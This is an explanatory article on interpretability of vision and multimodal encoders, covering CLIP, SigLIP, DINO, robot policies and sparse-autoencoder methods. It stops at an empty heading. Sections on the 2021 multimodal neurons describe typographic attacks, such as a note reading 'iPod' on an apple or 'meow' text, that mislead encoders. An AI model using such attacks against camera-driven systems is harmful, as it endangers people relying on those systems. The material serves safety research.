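# Interpretability of vision and multimodal encoders as a safety problem

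## What a vision encoder does and why its failures are a safety question of their own

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors, which are lists of numbers that other software can use. Multimodal chatbots need one to answer questions about a photograph, agents that operate a computer from screenshots need one to find the right button, and robots need one to locate objects. Interpretability research studies which parts of a neural network respond to what, and which parts a given output depends on. Most of this research has dealt with language models. Work on vision encoders is newer, and people concerned with AI safety disagree on whether it should be its own area of research.

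Nearly all the public evidence comes from encoders whose weights anyone can download, mainly CLIP (OpenAI), its open replication OpenCLIP, SigLIP (Google) and the DINO series (Meta). Companies that sell closed chatbots publish little about the encoders inside them, so researchers can apply findings from open encoders to those products only by analogy.

### From pixels to a vector

Most of these encoders are vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, the architecture behind language models, to pieces of images instead of words.

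The encoder cuts a photograph of an apple, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, into 14 × 14 = 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch consists of 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned matrix converts those numbers into a patch token, the vector that represents the patch inside the network. A token has 768 entries in the "Base" size of the model and 1,024 in the "Large" size. The encoder then adds a learned position vector to each token, because a transformer would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set. At the start of training, these position vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn from data that, for example, the fifteenth patch lies directly under the first.

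The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every image and corresponds to no part of the picture. It gathers information from the patches as it passes through the encoder.

The 197 tokens pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base model and 24 in the Large. Each layer does two things. Its attention heads (12 per layer in Base) move information between tokens: for every token, a head computes a set of weights over all 197, and adds up transformed copies of them in those proportions. A head can in this way carry information about the apple's stalk from one patch to the class token. Afterwards a small two-layer network, the MLP, processes each token by itself. Neither step overwrites what was there. Each adds its output to the running total:

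z′ = Attention(LN(z)) + z
z″ = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

Here z is the set of tokens entering the layer, z″ is the set leaving it, and LN is a rescaling step. The running total is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can work out how much a head contributed to the result, or subtract that contribution and see what changes. After the last layer, the encoder rescales the class token once more and outputs it as the summary of the whole image. Systems that need location information use the patch tokens instead.

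### What the training rewards

The architecture leaves open what the vectors will represent. That depends on the training, and the encoders in use fall into two camps.

CLIP learned from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained an image encoder together with a text encoder. They scaled all output vectors to length one, so that the dot product x·y of an image vector and a text vector measures their similarity. In each training step the two encoders processed 32,768 pairs, and for every image the model had to pick out its own caption from all 32,768. The loss for image i is

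−log [ exp(t·xᵢ·yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(t·xᵢ·yⱼ) ]

and a mirror-image term makes each caption pick out its image. The number t is a scale learned during training. Radford and colleagues capped it at 100, since training became unstable above that.

This objective doesn't distinguish a picture of an apple from a picture of the word "apple". Both the fruit and the word help match an image to a caption that mentions apples, and many images on the web contain words.

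SigLIP trains on captioned images, as CLIP does, but uses a different loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaces the choice among thousands of captions with a separate yes-or-no question for every pair. The loss for each pair is −log σ(z(t·x·y + b)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, z is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and b is a learned offset. Training starts with t at 10 and b at −10, so a pair with similarity zero begins with a match probability of about 0.00005. That is close to the true rate in a batch of tens of thousands, where only one caption fits each image. The aim was efficiency, since no calculation has to run over the whole batch at once. The sigmoid loss did clearly better than CLIP's for batches under about 16,000 pairs, and the gap closed above that.

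An encoder trained in this way could in principle reject every candidate label. However, *BiCLIP* (2026) notes that people who classify images with SigLIP typically normalise its scores over the candidate labels, as with CLIP, so some label is always chosen.

Self-supervised encoders learn from images without captions. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained a "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher" whose weights are a moving average of the student's own past weights. The two receive different crops of the same image, and the student's class token must produce the same distribution of scores as the teacher's. Some patches are also blanked out in the student's copy, and the student must match the teacher's outputs for them. The training set held 142 million images and no captions. They argued that captions only approximate what an image contains, so an encoder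 trained on them may miss fine detail. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, scaled the method up to 7 billion parameters and then compressed the result into a family of smaller models. Long training runs had degraded the patch tokens of large models, so they added a training term that keeps the similarities between patches stable.

### Zero-shot classification

A CLIP-style encoder can sort images into categories it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each candidate label into a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", then runs the sentences through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder. The user multiplies the similarity between the picture and each sentence by the scale, and applies a softmax to convert the results into probabilities. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test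 with 1,000 categories, which matches ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. The labels are "apple" and "iPod", and the scale is 100. In the second row, the apple has a paper note on it that reads "iPod".

| Image | Similarity to "apple" | Similarity to "iPod" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.30 | 0.25 | 99% apple |
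| Apple with note | 0.28 | 0.31 | 95% iPod |

In the first row, the scaled scores are 30 and 25, so the odds are e⁵ to 1, or about 148 to 1. In the second row, they are 28 and 31, so the odds are e³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, the other way. The similarity to "apple" has dropped by only 0.02, and the image vector still lies close to captions about apples. Multiplying the similarities by 100 turns a small shift into near certainty.

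If the user now adds a third label, "an apple with a note that reads iPod", and its similarity is 0.34, that label gets 95% of the probability and the error disappears, even though the encoder hasn't changed. A wrong answer can come from the image's vector or from the labels it is compared with, and one can't tell which from the answer alone.

### Where the encoder sits

An open multimodal chatbot has three parts. The encoder produces patch tokens from the image, and a projector, usually a small network, maps them into the language model's input space. The language model then processes them alongside the user's question.

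Some robots are modular, with an encoder that feeds an object detector or a planner and a separate controller that moves the arm. A vision mistake then shows up as a wrong name or position, which an engineer can log and inspect.

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy has no such checkpoint, because it never has to output a description of what it has recognised. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes the best-known open example, a multimodal chatbot retrained to move a robot. It runs the camera image through SigLIP and DINOv2 side by side, joins the two sets of patch tokens, and passes them through a projector into Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model then outputs seven numbers for the movement of the arm and gripper, each rounded to one of 256 steps. The two encoders are paired because DINOv2 supplies spatial detail and SigLIP supplies the connection with language, as *Transferring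 Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications* (2025) also describes.

### The multimodal neurons of 2021

The apple with the note comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI study of CLIP's image encoder. It appeared in March, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP. The version the team studied most was a convolutional network, an older design than the vision transformer, so they examined single neurons in its last convolutional layer rather than tokens or attention heads. It had the same training objective as the vision transformer version.

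To find out what a neuron responded to, the researchers optimised an artificial image to activate it as strongly as possible, collected the real images that activated it most, and rendered English words as images to see which ones activated it. For a few neurons, they also sampled images at every level of activation and had a person sort them without knowing the level. They labelled about 650 images this way for a neuron that responded to Donald Trump. Among images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence.

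The CLIP neuron that started the project responded to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, drawings of the character, spiders, and a picture of the word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists had found a similar cell in a patient's brain, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name. Another CLIP neuron, the finance neuron, fired for piggy banks and the string "$$$". The team sampled 50 neurons, judged 76% interpretable, and said 18% responded to a mixture of unrelated things. They could make no sense of the remaining 6%. Because the sample was small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

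If one neuron responds to both an object and its written name, adding the name to an image may make the model classify the image as that object. Alec Radford, who built CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read and proposed the experiment, which Chelsea Voss carried out. The Decoder showed the result that became famous, in which CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note as an iPod. CLIP also classified a poodle overlaid with dollar signs as a piggy bank. A picture of a meerkat with "iPod" printed across it eight times scored 95.5% for iPod and 0.2% for meerkat. OpenAI named these typographic attacks. The 2021 pictures do not establish how often the attacks succeed or which later models they work on, so both need to be measured.

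The OpenAI team acknowledged that reading neurons one at a time also had limits. CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay along a direction spanning many neurons. Later researchers have looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a dictionary of them.

### Whether the problem is a separate one

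A language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces, and a researcher can pass almost any intermediate vector through the model's output matrix to see which word pieces it is closest to. Vision encoders are harder to read because, as Sonia Joseph pointed out in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), vision has no such canonical dictionary. A yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". As a substitute, Joseph passed every patch token of a vision transformer through its final classifier, which has 1,000 ImageNet categories. This worked surprisingly well on an image of a cat sitting in a toilet, labeling the cat patches as cat and the toilet patches as toilet, even though the model had been trained only to give each whole image one label. But the same method also labeled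 the middle of a green apple "bagel" and a group of children "abaya". With only 1,000 categories available, it is hard to tell whether the encoder made a mistake or the classifier lacked a suitable category.

CLIP's text encoder helps, but it supplies words only for the final vector, and a DINO encoder comes with no words. One reader who replied to Joseph expected image models to rely heavily on useful concepts that people have no names for, and thought this was a reason to study them early. Attention adds another complication because every patch in a vision transformer can draw on every other, whereas information in a typical language model flows only from earlier words to later ones. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) also derives its list of open challenges from the differences between multimodal models and language models.

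Anyone who can put an object in front of the camera can control part of the system's input. Someone could influence a warehouse robot this way without an account, a password or any knowledge of the weights. OpenAI wrote that a typographic attack "requires no more technology than pen and paper".

When many systems reuse the same vision encoder, they can all inherit its weaknesses. Siméoni and colleagues present DINOv3 as a single backbone that can serve many tasks with its weights frozen. *UltraBench 2* (2026) tests four of its smaller versions on medical ultrasound, which is very different from the 1.689 billion Instagram images used to train the original. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) list providing visual features to language models among the purposes of their encoder, *SigLIP 2*. A single robot can also use the same encoders for more than one camera. The extended OpenVLA in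 *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this with its room and wrist cameras, so the second camera adds another angle but no independent check on the encoders' errors. One encoder can also affect another through its training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that the 2 billion image-caption pairs in LAION-2B, which others used to train OpenCLIP, had been filtered using OpenAI's CLIP. That filter may well have given high scores to images whose captions only repeated the words printed on them.

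The reuse argument is weaker, however, when a public encoder is modified for its new use. OpenVLA reports that the encoders had to be retrained along with the rest of the policy to get good performance. The robot therefore runs a modified version of the public encoder, and an audit of the original may not hold for it.

The remaining reason is that the encoder's errors come before any later reasoning. If two scenes produce the same vectors, no later reasoning can tell them apart. William Rudman of Brown University described a similar case in the talk *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*. The encoders of multimodal chatbots place geometrically dissimilar shapes in the same regions of their vector space, and the chatbots score close to zero when asked to count the sides of abstract figures. The vectors are close rather than identical, though, so a later component might learn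 with training to tell the shapes apart.

Sceptics reply that most of this is ordinary robustness research. Stickers that fool image classifiers existed before CLIP, and Goh and colleagues compared their attacks with them. Radford and colleagues found that, by the usual measures, CLIP was much more robust than ImageNet-trained models of equal accuracy. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought a relatively small number of extra training examples could break the unwanted associations (Kahn, 2021, *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*). That may be right for a given association once somebody has found it. But users also want encoders to read. A robot that ignored all writing would ignore "danger: high voltage" along with the misleading note, so the remedy cannot simply be an encoder that ignores words.

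Another reader accepted the problem but doubted the method, telling Joseph that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks part by part, had yet to do anything useful in any domain, so extending it to images could hardly be crucial. This reader thought the obstacle was getting the method to work at all, and saw little reason to expect that a method that worked for language would fail for vision. Joseph largely accepted the point about emphasis but maintained that images may be the more general case and language the special one, since human culture has already divided language into nameable parts.

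Much robotics research relies on end-to-end testing of the whole system. OpenVLA compared its policy with others by success rate over 29 tasks, and chose among base models by similar trials. This approach is reasonable because such tests count the failures that matter, and an encoder error that the language model corrects does no harm. But the tests are less useful for explaining failures. Although OpenVLA's trials established that the encoders needed retraining, its explanation that the original encoders lacked fine spatial detail remained a hypothesis. Tests also cannot reveal a failure that nobody thought to provoke. Sutskever worried in 2021 about "hidden vulnerabilities that are not apparent from testing".

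The 2021 work offers mixed evidence on this. Goh and colleagues found some of their attacks by brute force, without looking inside the network. They tried the names of ImageNet categories as overlaid text and found that "rifle", "pizza" and "iPod" worked. They found others by going through neurons that responded to particular strings, and learned that "meow" makes the model label pictures as Siamese cats and "trash" makes it label them as waste containers. A tester with a list of category names would not have tried "meow". The reader who doubted Joseph's project had asked that interpretability do some specific job better than existing methods, at least in a test bed. The "meow" attack suggests that it could, but Goh and colleagues did not report a comparison with a second team that searched for attacks for the same number of hours without access to the neurons.

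## Training a dictionary of features on an encoder

A concept such as San Francisco, a printed word or a warning sign may have no neuron of its own, so an auditor who wants to know whether an encoder represents it has to look for directions in activation space. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of these directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. A feature is one dictionary entry together with its strength on each token.

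### Why single neurons mix concepts

If each of the 768 entries in a Base-size encoder's token stood for one thing, the encoder could represent only 768 things, far fewer than appear in photographs. Networks appear to get around this limit by superposition, in which they represent each concept as a direction spread over many neurons and let the directions overlap. Each neuron then takes part in many directions and responds to unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. The OpenAI team could still make sense of most of the CLIP neurons it sampled, so Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) go too far for CLIP when they write, in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, that superposition makes a network's own neurons fundamentally uninterpretable.

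The linear representation hypothesis states the idea precisely. It holds that an activation h with p entries is approximately a weighted sum of directions from a dictionary,

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

under three conditions:

- The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions (m ≫ p).
- The directions have length one and are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of any two stays within a small bound.
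- Only a few of the weights z differ from zero for any one activation.

Many thousands of directions can meet the second condition in 768 dimensions. Only 768 can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but two picked at random typically overlap little, with a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.04, in magnitude.

Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a dictionary can satisfy all three conditions and still contain directions that mean nothing to anyone. Some concepts may also occupy a plane or a curved surface rather than a single direction. The hypothesis gives researchers a reason to try an SAE, but they still need to test each resulting feature.

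### The autoencoder

The auditor runs many images through the frozen encoder, stores the activations at one layer, and trains the SAE on them without labels. For an activation h, the SAE computes a code z and a reconstruction ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and b is an offset, often near the average activation. In its basic form, training minimises

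‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second sums the entries of the code, so using features increases the loss, and λ controls by how much. Most recipes fix each direction at length one. Otherwise training could lengthen the directions and shrink the code, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

A toy case in two dimensions shows the mechanism. The dictionary has three directions 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.866) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.866). All biases are zero, and the encoder and decoder use the same three directions.

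| Input | Dot products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Code | Reconstruction | Squared length left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.90, −0.36, −0.54 | (0.9, 0, 0) | (0.9, 0) | about 1% |
| (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.433) | 25% |

The first input lies almost along d₁, and one feature describes it well. The second input is exactly d₁ + d₂, so the code (1, 1, 0) would rebuild it perfectly. The encoder outputs half of that because of interference. The dot product of d₁ and d₂ is −0.5, so each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. A trained SAE can correct for part of this because it has separate encoder weights, and in 768 dimensions any two directions interfere far less. But hundreds of features may be active at once, and the small amounts of interference add up.

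### Tokens, layer and size

CLIP's zero-shot classifier uses the class token, so a dictionary trained on that token describes the vector that determines the label. However, it gives only one code per image and can't show where in the image a feature is active. A dictionary trained on patch tokens can show this, and it describes the vectors that chatbots and robot policies receive. Patch tokens also provide much more training data, about 250 million tokens from the 1.28 million ImageNet images.

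Patch codes are harder to read. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, which uses patches of 32 × 32 pixels. Between 300 and 700 features were active on a patch, compared with 20 to 50 per word piece in GPT-2, an older language model. Patches at the centre of the picture had more active features than those at the edges. The class token had few active features in the early layers and many more from about layer 6 or 7. A list of 500 active features is too long to explain a patch well. An auditor who needs a shorter description of the whole image can take each feature's highest value over all patches, as Chiaburu and colleagues do, and read only the features with the highest values.

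The choice of layer depends partly on what the auditor wants to do with the features. Joseph and colleagues suppressed features to remove an unwanted cue, such as the background behind a bird, and got the best results in the middle layers. In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features could move CLIP's output strongly towards particular words.

Layer and size also affect whether a second training run finds the same features. SAE training starts from random weights, so two runs on identical data can end with different dictionaries. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing a feature from the encoder's activations, recording how the output changed, and doing the same with the closest matching feature from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

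| Encoder and layer | Dictionary size | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |

Changing the encoder barely affected the percentages, but moving to an earlier layer or doubling the dictionary size changed them a lot. The layer 6 dictionaries were also the densest, with 552 features active per token, so density may explain part of the drop. Each SAE was trained on only 4,000 images, and the percentages might be higher with more.

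A larger dictionary also has advantages. It finds more specific features, where a small one tends to find general ones, and it gives the auditor more features to work with. Joseph and colleagues took a quarter of the neurons and a quarter of the SAE features at layer 11, increased their activations one at a time, and counted how many words in a 5,000-word vocabulary they could make CLIP favour. They reached about 50 words with the neurons and about 550 with the features. But they tested fewer than 200 neurons and roughly 12,000 features, and similar proportions of both were steerable, so the gain came from having many more directions to try rather than from each one being more likely to be steerable.

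Dictionaries are commonly four to eight times the width of the encoder, and researchers have trained one with 32,000 entries on DINOv2. An auditor has reason to choose a large dictionary to find one rare cue, or a small one to get a list of features that other people can reproduce.

### Rules for keeping the code sparse

The loss above uses an L1 penalty, which lets a crowded patch use more features than a blank one. The auditor can set the number of features only indirectly, by trying values of λ. The penalty also shrinks every coefficient, including correct ones. For the toy input (0.9, 0.1), the best coefficient on d₁ is 0.9 − λ/2, which is 0.8 when λ = 0.2.

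TopK drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries of each code and sets the rest to zero. The auditor knows exactly how many features each token uses, but a patch of empty sky gets as many as a patch of crowded street. BatchTopK keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of tokens, averaging k per token, so detailed patches can use more than k features. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged.

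A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, is trained to reconstruct each activation several times using increasingly large portions of its dictionary, for instance the first 500 entries, then the first 2,000, then all of them. Because the early entries must reconstruct the activation without the later ones, they tend to represent general concepts, while the later entries add detail.

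With matching pursuit, the SAE computes the code by picking the direction that fits best, subtracting its contribution, and repeating the search on what remains. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) note in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* that every step uses the same dictionary. Repeating the search corrects interference: on the toy input (0.5, 0.866), where the ordinary encoder left 25% unexplained, three steps (d₁, then d₂, then d₁ again) leave under 5%. The drawback is that the steps have to run one after another.

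Archetypal SAEs restrict where the directions may lie. In ordinary training a direction can end up anywhere, including places no activation ever reaches. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, sorted the encoder's activations on ImageNet into 32,000 clusters and required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of the cluster centres:

D = WC

The rows of C are the centres, and each row of W contains nonnegative weights that sum to one. A relaxed version lets each dictionary entry differ from its weighted average of the centres by up to a small fixed amount. The comparison of the rules used DINOv2 and dictionaries of 2,000 entries. Stability in this table is the average cosine between the directions from one run and their best one-to-one matches in another, so 1 would mean identical dictionaries.

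| Rule | Variance explained | Stability across runs |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Relaxed archetypal, with TopK | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, showed that the stability in the last row came from the shared starting point rather than the archetypal restriction. Every archetypal run had started with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so the runs were identical before training began. Brzozowski and Chung gave ordinary TopK SAEs the same starting point without the restriction. On DINOv2, the distance between two runs was 0.43 for ordinary SAEs with random starts, 0.24 for archetypal SAEs, and 0.07 for ordinary SAEs with the shared start. They also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on a language model, and found that the runs converged about half as fast as ordinary ones.

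Brzozowski and Chung's vision test used only one class of images, rabbits, and one set of training settings, but it still undercuts the original claim. If two runs start from the same point, their agreement is poor evidence that the encoder contains those features. Brzozowski and Chung leave open the possibility that the restriction is useful for other reasons. When Fel and colleagues tested how well a single feature could detect each known object in a collage, archetypal SAEs on DINOv2 reached 95% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK SAEs.

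No rule is best on every measure. The table suggests L1 for stability and TopK for accurate reconstruction, but Brzozowski and Chung note that earlier studies disagree on which is more stable. The number of features the rule lets through, k, may matter as much. On activations from text, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that a smaller k explained less of the variance but gave more stable dictionaries.

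### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the network but doesn't show how the network computed it. A transcoder is trained to imitate a layer's MLP by predicting the MLP's output from its input through a sparse code. An auditor can then see which input features produced which changes in the output.

A cross-layer transcoder goes further and predicts the MLP output at layer j from the codes of that layer and all earlier ones:

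ŷⱼ = Σᵢ≤ⱼ zᵢ Wᵢ→ⱼ

Each term is one layer's contribution, so the auditor can rank layers by how much they added. For a 12-layer encoder, this requires 78 decoder matrices, compared with 12 for ordinary transcoders.

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained both on CLIP's ViT-B/32, then swapped them in for the real MLPs and measured zero-shot accuracy. These are the results on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, with 128 features active per token in each layer:

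| MLPs replaced | Transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, class token only | 80.5% | 80.9% |
| Last 5 layers, all tokens | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| All 12 layers, all tokens | 70.1% | 68.9% |

The class-token result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the class token collects its information from the patches, and in that test the patches still went through the original MLPs. When the replacements handled the patches too, small errors built up from layer to layer and accuracy fell by more than ten points. Accuracy fell less in ViT-B/16, the version of CLIP with smaller patches, which scored 83.1% with JumpReLU cross-layer transcoders in all layers and for all tokens, compared with 84.3% originally.

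Cross-layer transcoders did not consistently improve accuracy, and their advantage is that they rank layers. To test the ranking, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last MLP and deleted the contribution of the highest-ranked layer for each image, which lowered accuracy from 80.5% to 74.9%. When they instead kept only the four highest-ranked layers, accuracy was 80.6%.

An SAE is the simpler choice for finding out what an encoder represents at a given point. MLP transcoders suit an auditor who has found a suspicious feature and wants to know where it came from. However, they don't cover attention, which carries information from an image patch containing text to the class token. Tracing that step requires other tools, such as transcoders for individual attention heads.

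### Training the encoder itself to be sparse

All these methods fit a dictionary to an encoder that has already been trained. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, instead trained CLIP from scratch so that its output would already be sparse. They widened the final output from 768 to 55,296 entries and put a ReLU after it so that no entry could be negative. They kept CLIP's loss, which matches images to captions, but lowered the cap on the scale that multiplies the similarities. They trained a Large encoder on 2.2 billion image-text pairs for about six passes.

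In small trials, the widening improved accuracy only when combined with the ReLU. Qin and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with TopK or an L1 penalty, but both did worse. They suspect that these methods force the code to be sparse before the model has learned much, whereas with the ReLU the sparsity develops gradually.

They compared the result with an ordinary encoder they trained on the same data and with a published SAE for CLIP's smaller ViT-B/32. Their interpretability measure, Clarity, is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate the same feature. The baseline for the image collection is 0.485.

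| Encoder | Entries active | Average over six zero-shot tests | ImageNet | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, original | 100% | 57.5% | 68.8% | – |
| ViT-B/32, rebuilt by the SAE | 2.8% | 56.6% | 67.5% | 0.519 |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary training | 100% | 75.1% | 78.0% | – |
| ViT-L/14, Sparse CLIP | 0.66% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 0.549 |

Fitting a dictionary after training lowered performance by 0.9 points on average, while training for sparsity raised it by 0.5. These results aren't directly comparable, because the encoders differ in size and training data, and the SAE was trained only on ImageNet. Sparse CLIP also did worse than the ordinary encoder on some tasks, such as retrieving an image from its caption, where its top result was correct 43.7% of the time, compared with 45.5%. Its Clarity score is further above the baseline than the SAE's, but both margins are small, and a person may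 not be able to name what similar-looking images share.

The wider output adds 14% to the size of the vision encoder, and Qin and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra parameters. The larger problem for an auditor is that the encoder has to be trained this way. Sparse CLIP's features don't carry over to the ordinary CLIP inside an existing product. Even in Sparse CLIP, the layers before the output are still dense.

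A feature's label from one training checkpoint may be wrong at the next. For example, one feature at first responded most to goatees, later to the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

### Explaining heads and embeddings with lists of words

With a CLIP-style encoder, the auditor can avoid learning a dictionary at all and use phrases, run through the text encoder, as the dictionary.

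In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt used text descriptions to characterise CLIP's attention heads. The class token's final value is a sum, so they could isolate each head's contribution and project it into the space shared by images and text. They collected each head's contributions over many images. From a large pool of short descriptions, their algorithm picks the one whose direction accounts for the most variation in those contributions, removes that direction, and repeats. If the resulting list consists mostly of colours, the head probably deals with colour. They found heads for colour, shape and location, among others, but many heads had no single clear role. The method covers only what a head adds directly to the output, not its effects through later layers.

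SpLiCE, which Usha Bhalla and colleagues published in 2024, explains the embedding of a single image. It starts from a fixed list of common words, runs them through the text encoder to get a matrix C of word vectors, and looks for a few weights w, none of them negative, that minimise

‖x − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

where x is the image vector. Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of CLIP's space, so SpLiCE first subtracts the average from each. The apple with the "iPod" note might come out as a mixture of "apple", "ipod" and "paper", which would tell an auditor at once that the encoder had registered both the fruit and the writing.

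The formula is the SAE loss with the dictionary fixed in advance. Fixing the dictionary removes the variation between training runs and gives every entry a name from the start, but the method can only find what is in the dictionary. Qin and colleagues raise this objection to a related method that ties CLIP's output to a set vocabulary. The objection is serious for an audit because the cue that causes trouble may be something nobody thought to put into words. Neither method works directly on DINOv2 or DINOv3 as Meta trained them, because those models have no text encoder.

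### How a dictionary fails

Some features are dead, meaning they never activate. The auditor can find them by counting activations over a large set of images. The share of dead features varies widely between published dictionaries. Fel and colleagues report almost no dead features on DINOv2. In the ViT-B/32 SAE that Qin and colleagues tested, only 45% of the features activated on at least two of the 1.2 million ImageNet training images. Dead features do no direct harm, but they leave the dictionary with fewer working features than its nominal size. Gadgil and colleagues note that a lower learning rate can reduce their number.

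Differences between training runs are easy to miss because each dictionary looks sensible by itself. Comparing feature directions across two runs isn't a reliable check, since features with similar directions can have different effects. At layer 6 of DINOv2, Li found 512 pairs of features whose encoder and decoder directions both matched well, but 208 of those pairs failed the removal test. A better shortcut is to compare what the two features add to the tokens at the layer being studied. This comparison disagreed with the full test on at most 34 of 2,560 pairs, and it doesn't require running the later layers.

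Li also checked whether the missing features had been divided up differently in the second dictionary. Using a weighted combination of all the second dictionary's features raised the number of passes at layer 6 only from 304 to 345, so most had not been. An auditor can train several SAEs and rely on the features that recur. At layer 6, 50 of the 640 features Li sampled passed in all four other runs, and at layer 11 with the small dictionary, 368 did. An auditor can instead pool the runs. Gadgil and colleagues averaged the reconstructions of several SAEs, which amounts to joining their dictionaries, and got better reconstruction and stability than from one large SAE with the same number of features, though they tested this only on language models.

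Splitting occurs when a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow features in a larger dictionary. "Bird" might turn into separate features for gulls, owls and pelicans. A broad feature may also remain but stop responding to some members of its category. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which is higher when both the broad and the narrow feature activate. An auditor who suppresses "bird" and tests only on gulls would then miss that the suppression fails on pelicans.

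In images, SAEs also split concepts across space. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, trace this partly to the loss, which scores each patch separately. Shuffling an image's patches would not change the loss, so training doesn't reward a feature for covering a whole lawn rather than scattered bits of it. The researchers added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share features, and a second set of features for local detail. With a TopK SAE on DINOv2, this raised the best feature for each object class from 58% to 65% of the score of a linear probe, a classifier trained with labels for that class. The new SAE reconstructed activations less accurately, mostly in fine detail. An auditor looking for typographic attacks should therefore check that it still detects small printed words.

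The last check is to replace the real activation in the encoder with the reconstruction and measure how well the system still performs. Averaging the results can hide a large drop on one test. With the ViT-B/32 SAE, accuracy fell by 1.3 points on ImageNet, which the SAE was trained on, but by 3.8 points on a test of flower species (from 73.3% to 69.5%). The auditor's list of features omits whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, but the chatbot or robot that uses the encoder still receives it. A dictionary for a warehouse robot's encoder therefore needs to be trained and tested on pictures of warehouses.

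## Naming the features and checking the names

The features of a trained SAE are identified only by number, and there are thousands of them. To name one, the auditor usually runs a large set of images through the encoder and the SAE, looks at the images that activate the feature most, and guesses what they have in common. If they all show lakes or rivers, the guess might be "water". To check the name, the auditor should use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new images, then compare the predictions with the actual activations.

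Chiaburu and colleagues note that studies of vision SAEs very often report only how well the dictionary reconstructs activations and how its directions are arranged, without checking whether people can understand the features.

### What the top images leave out

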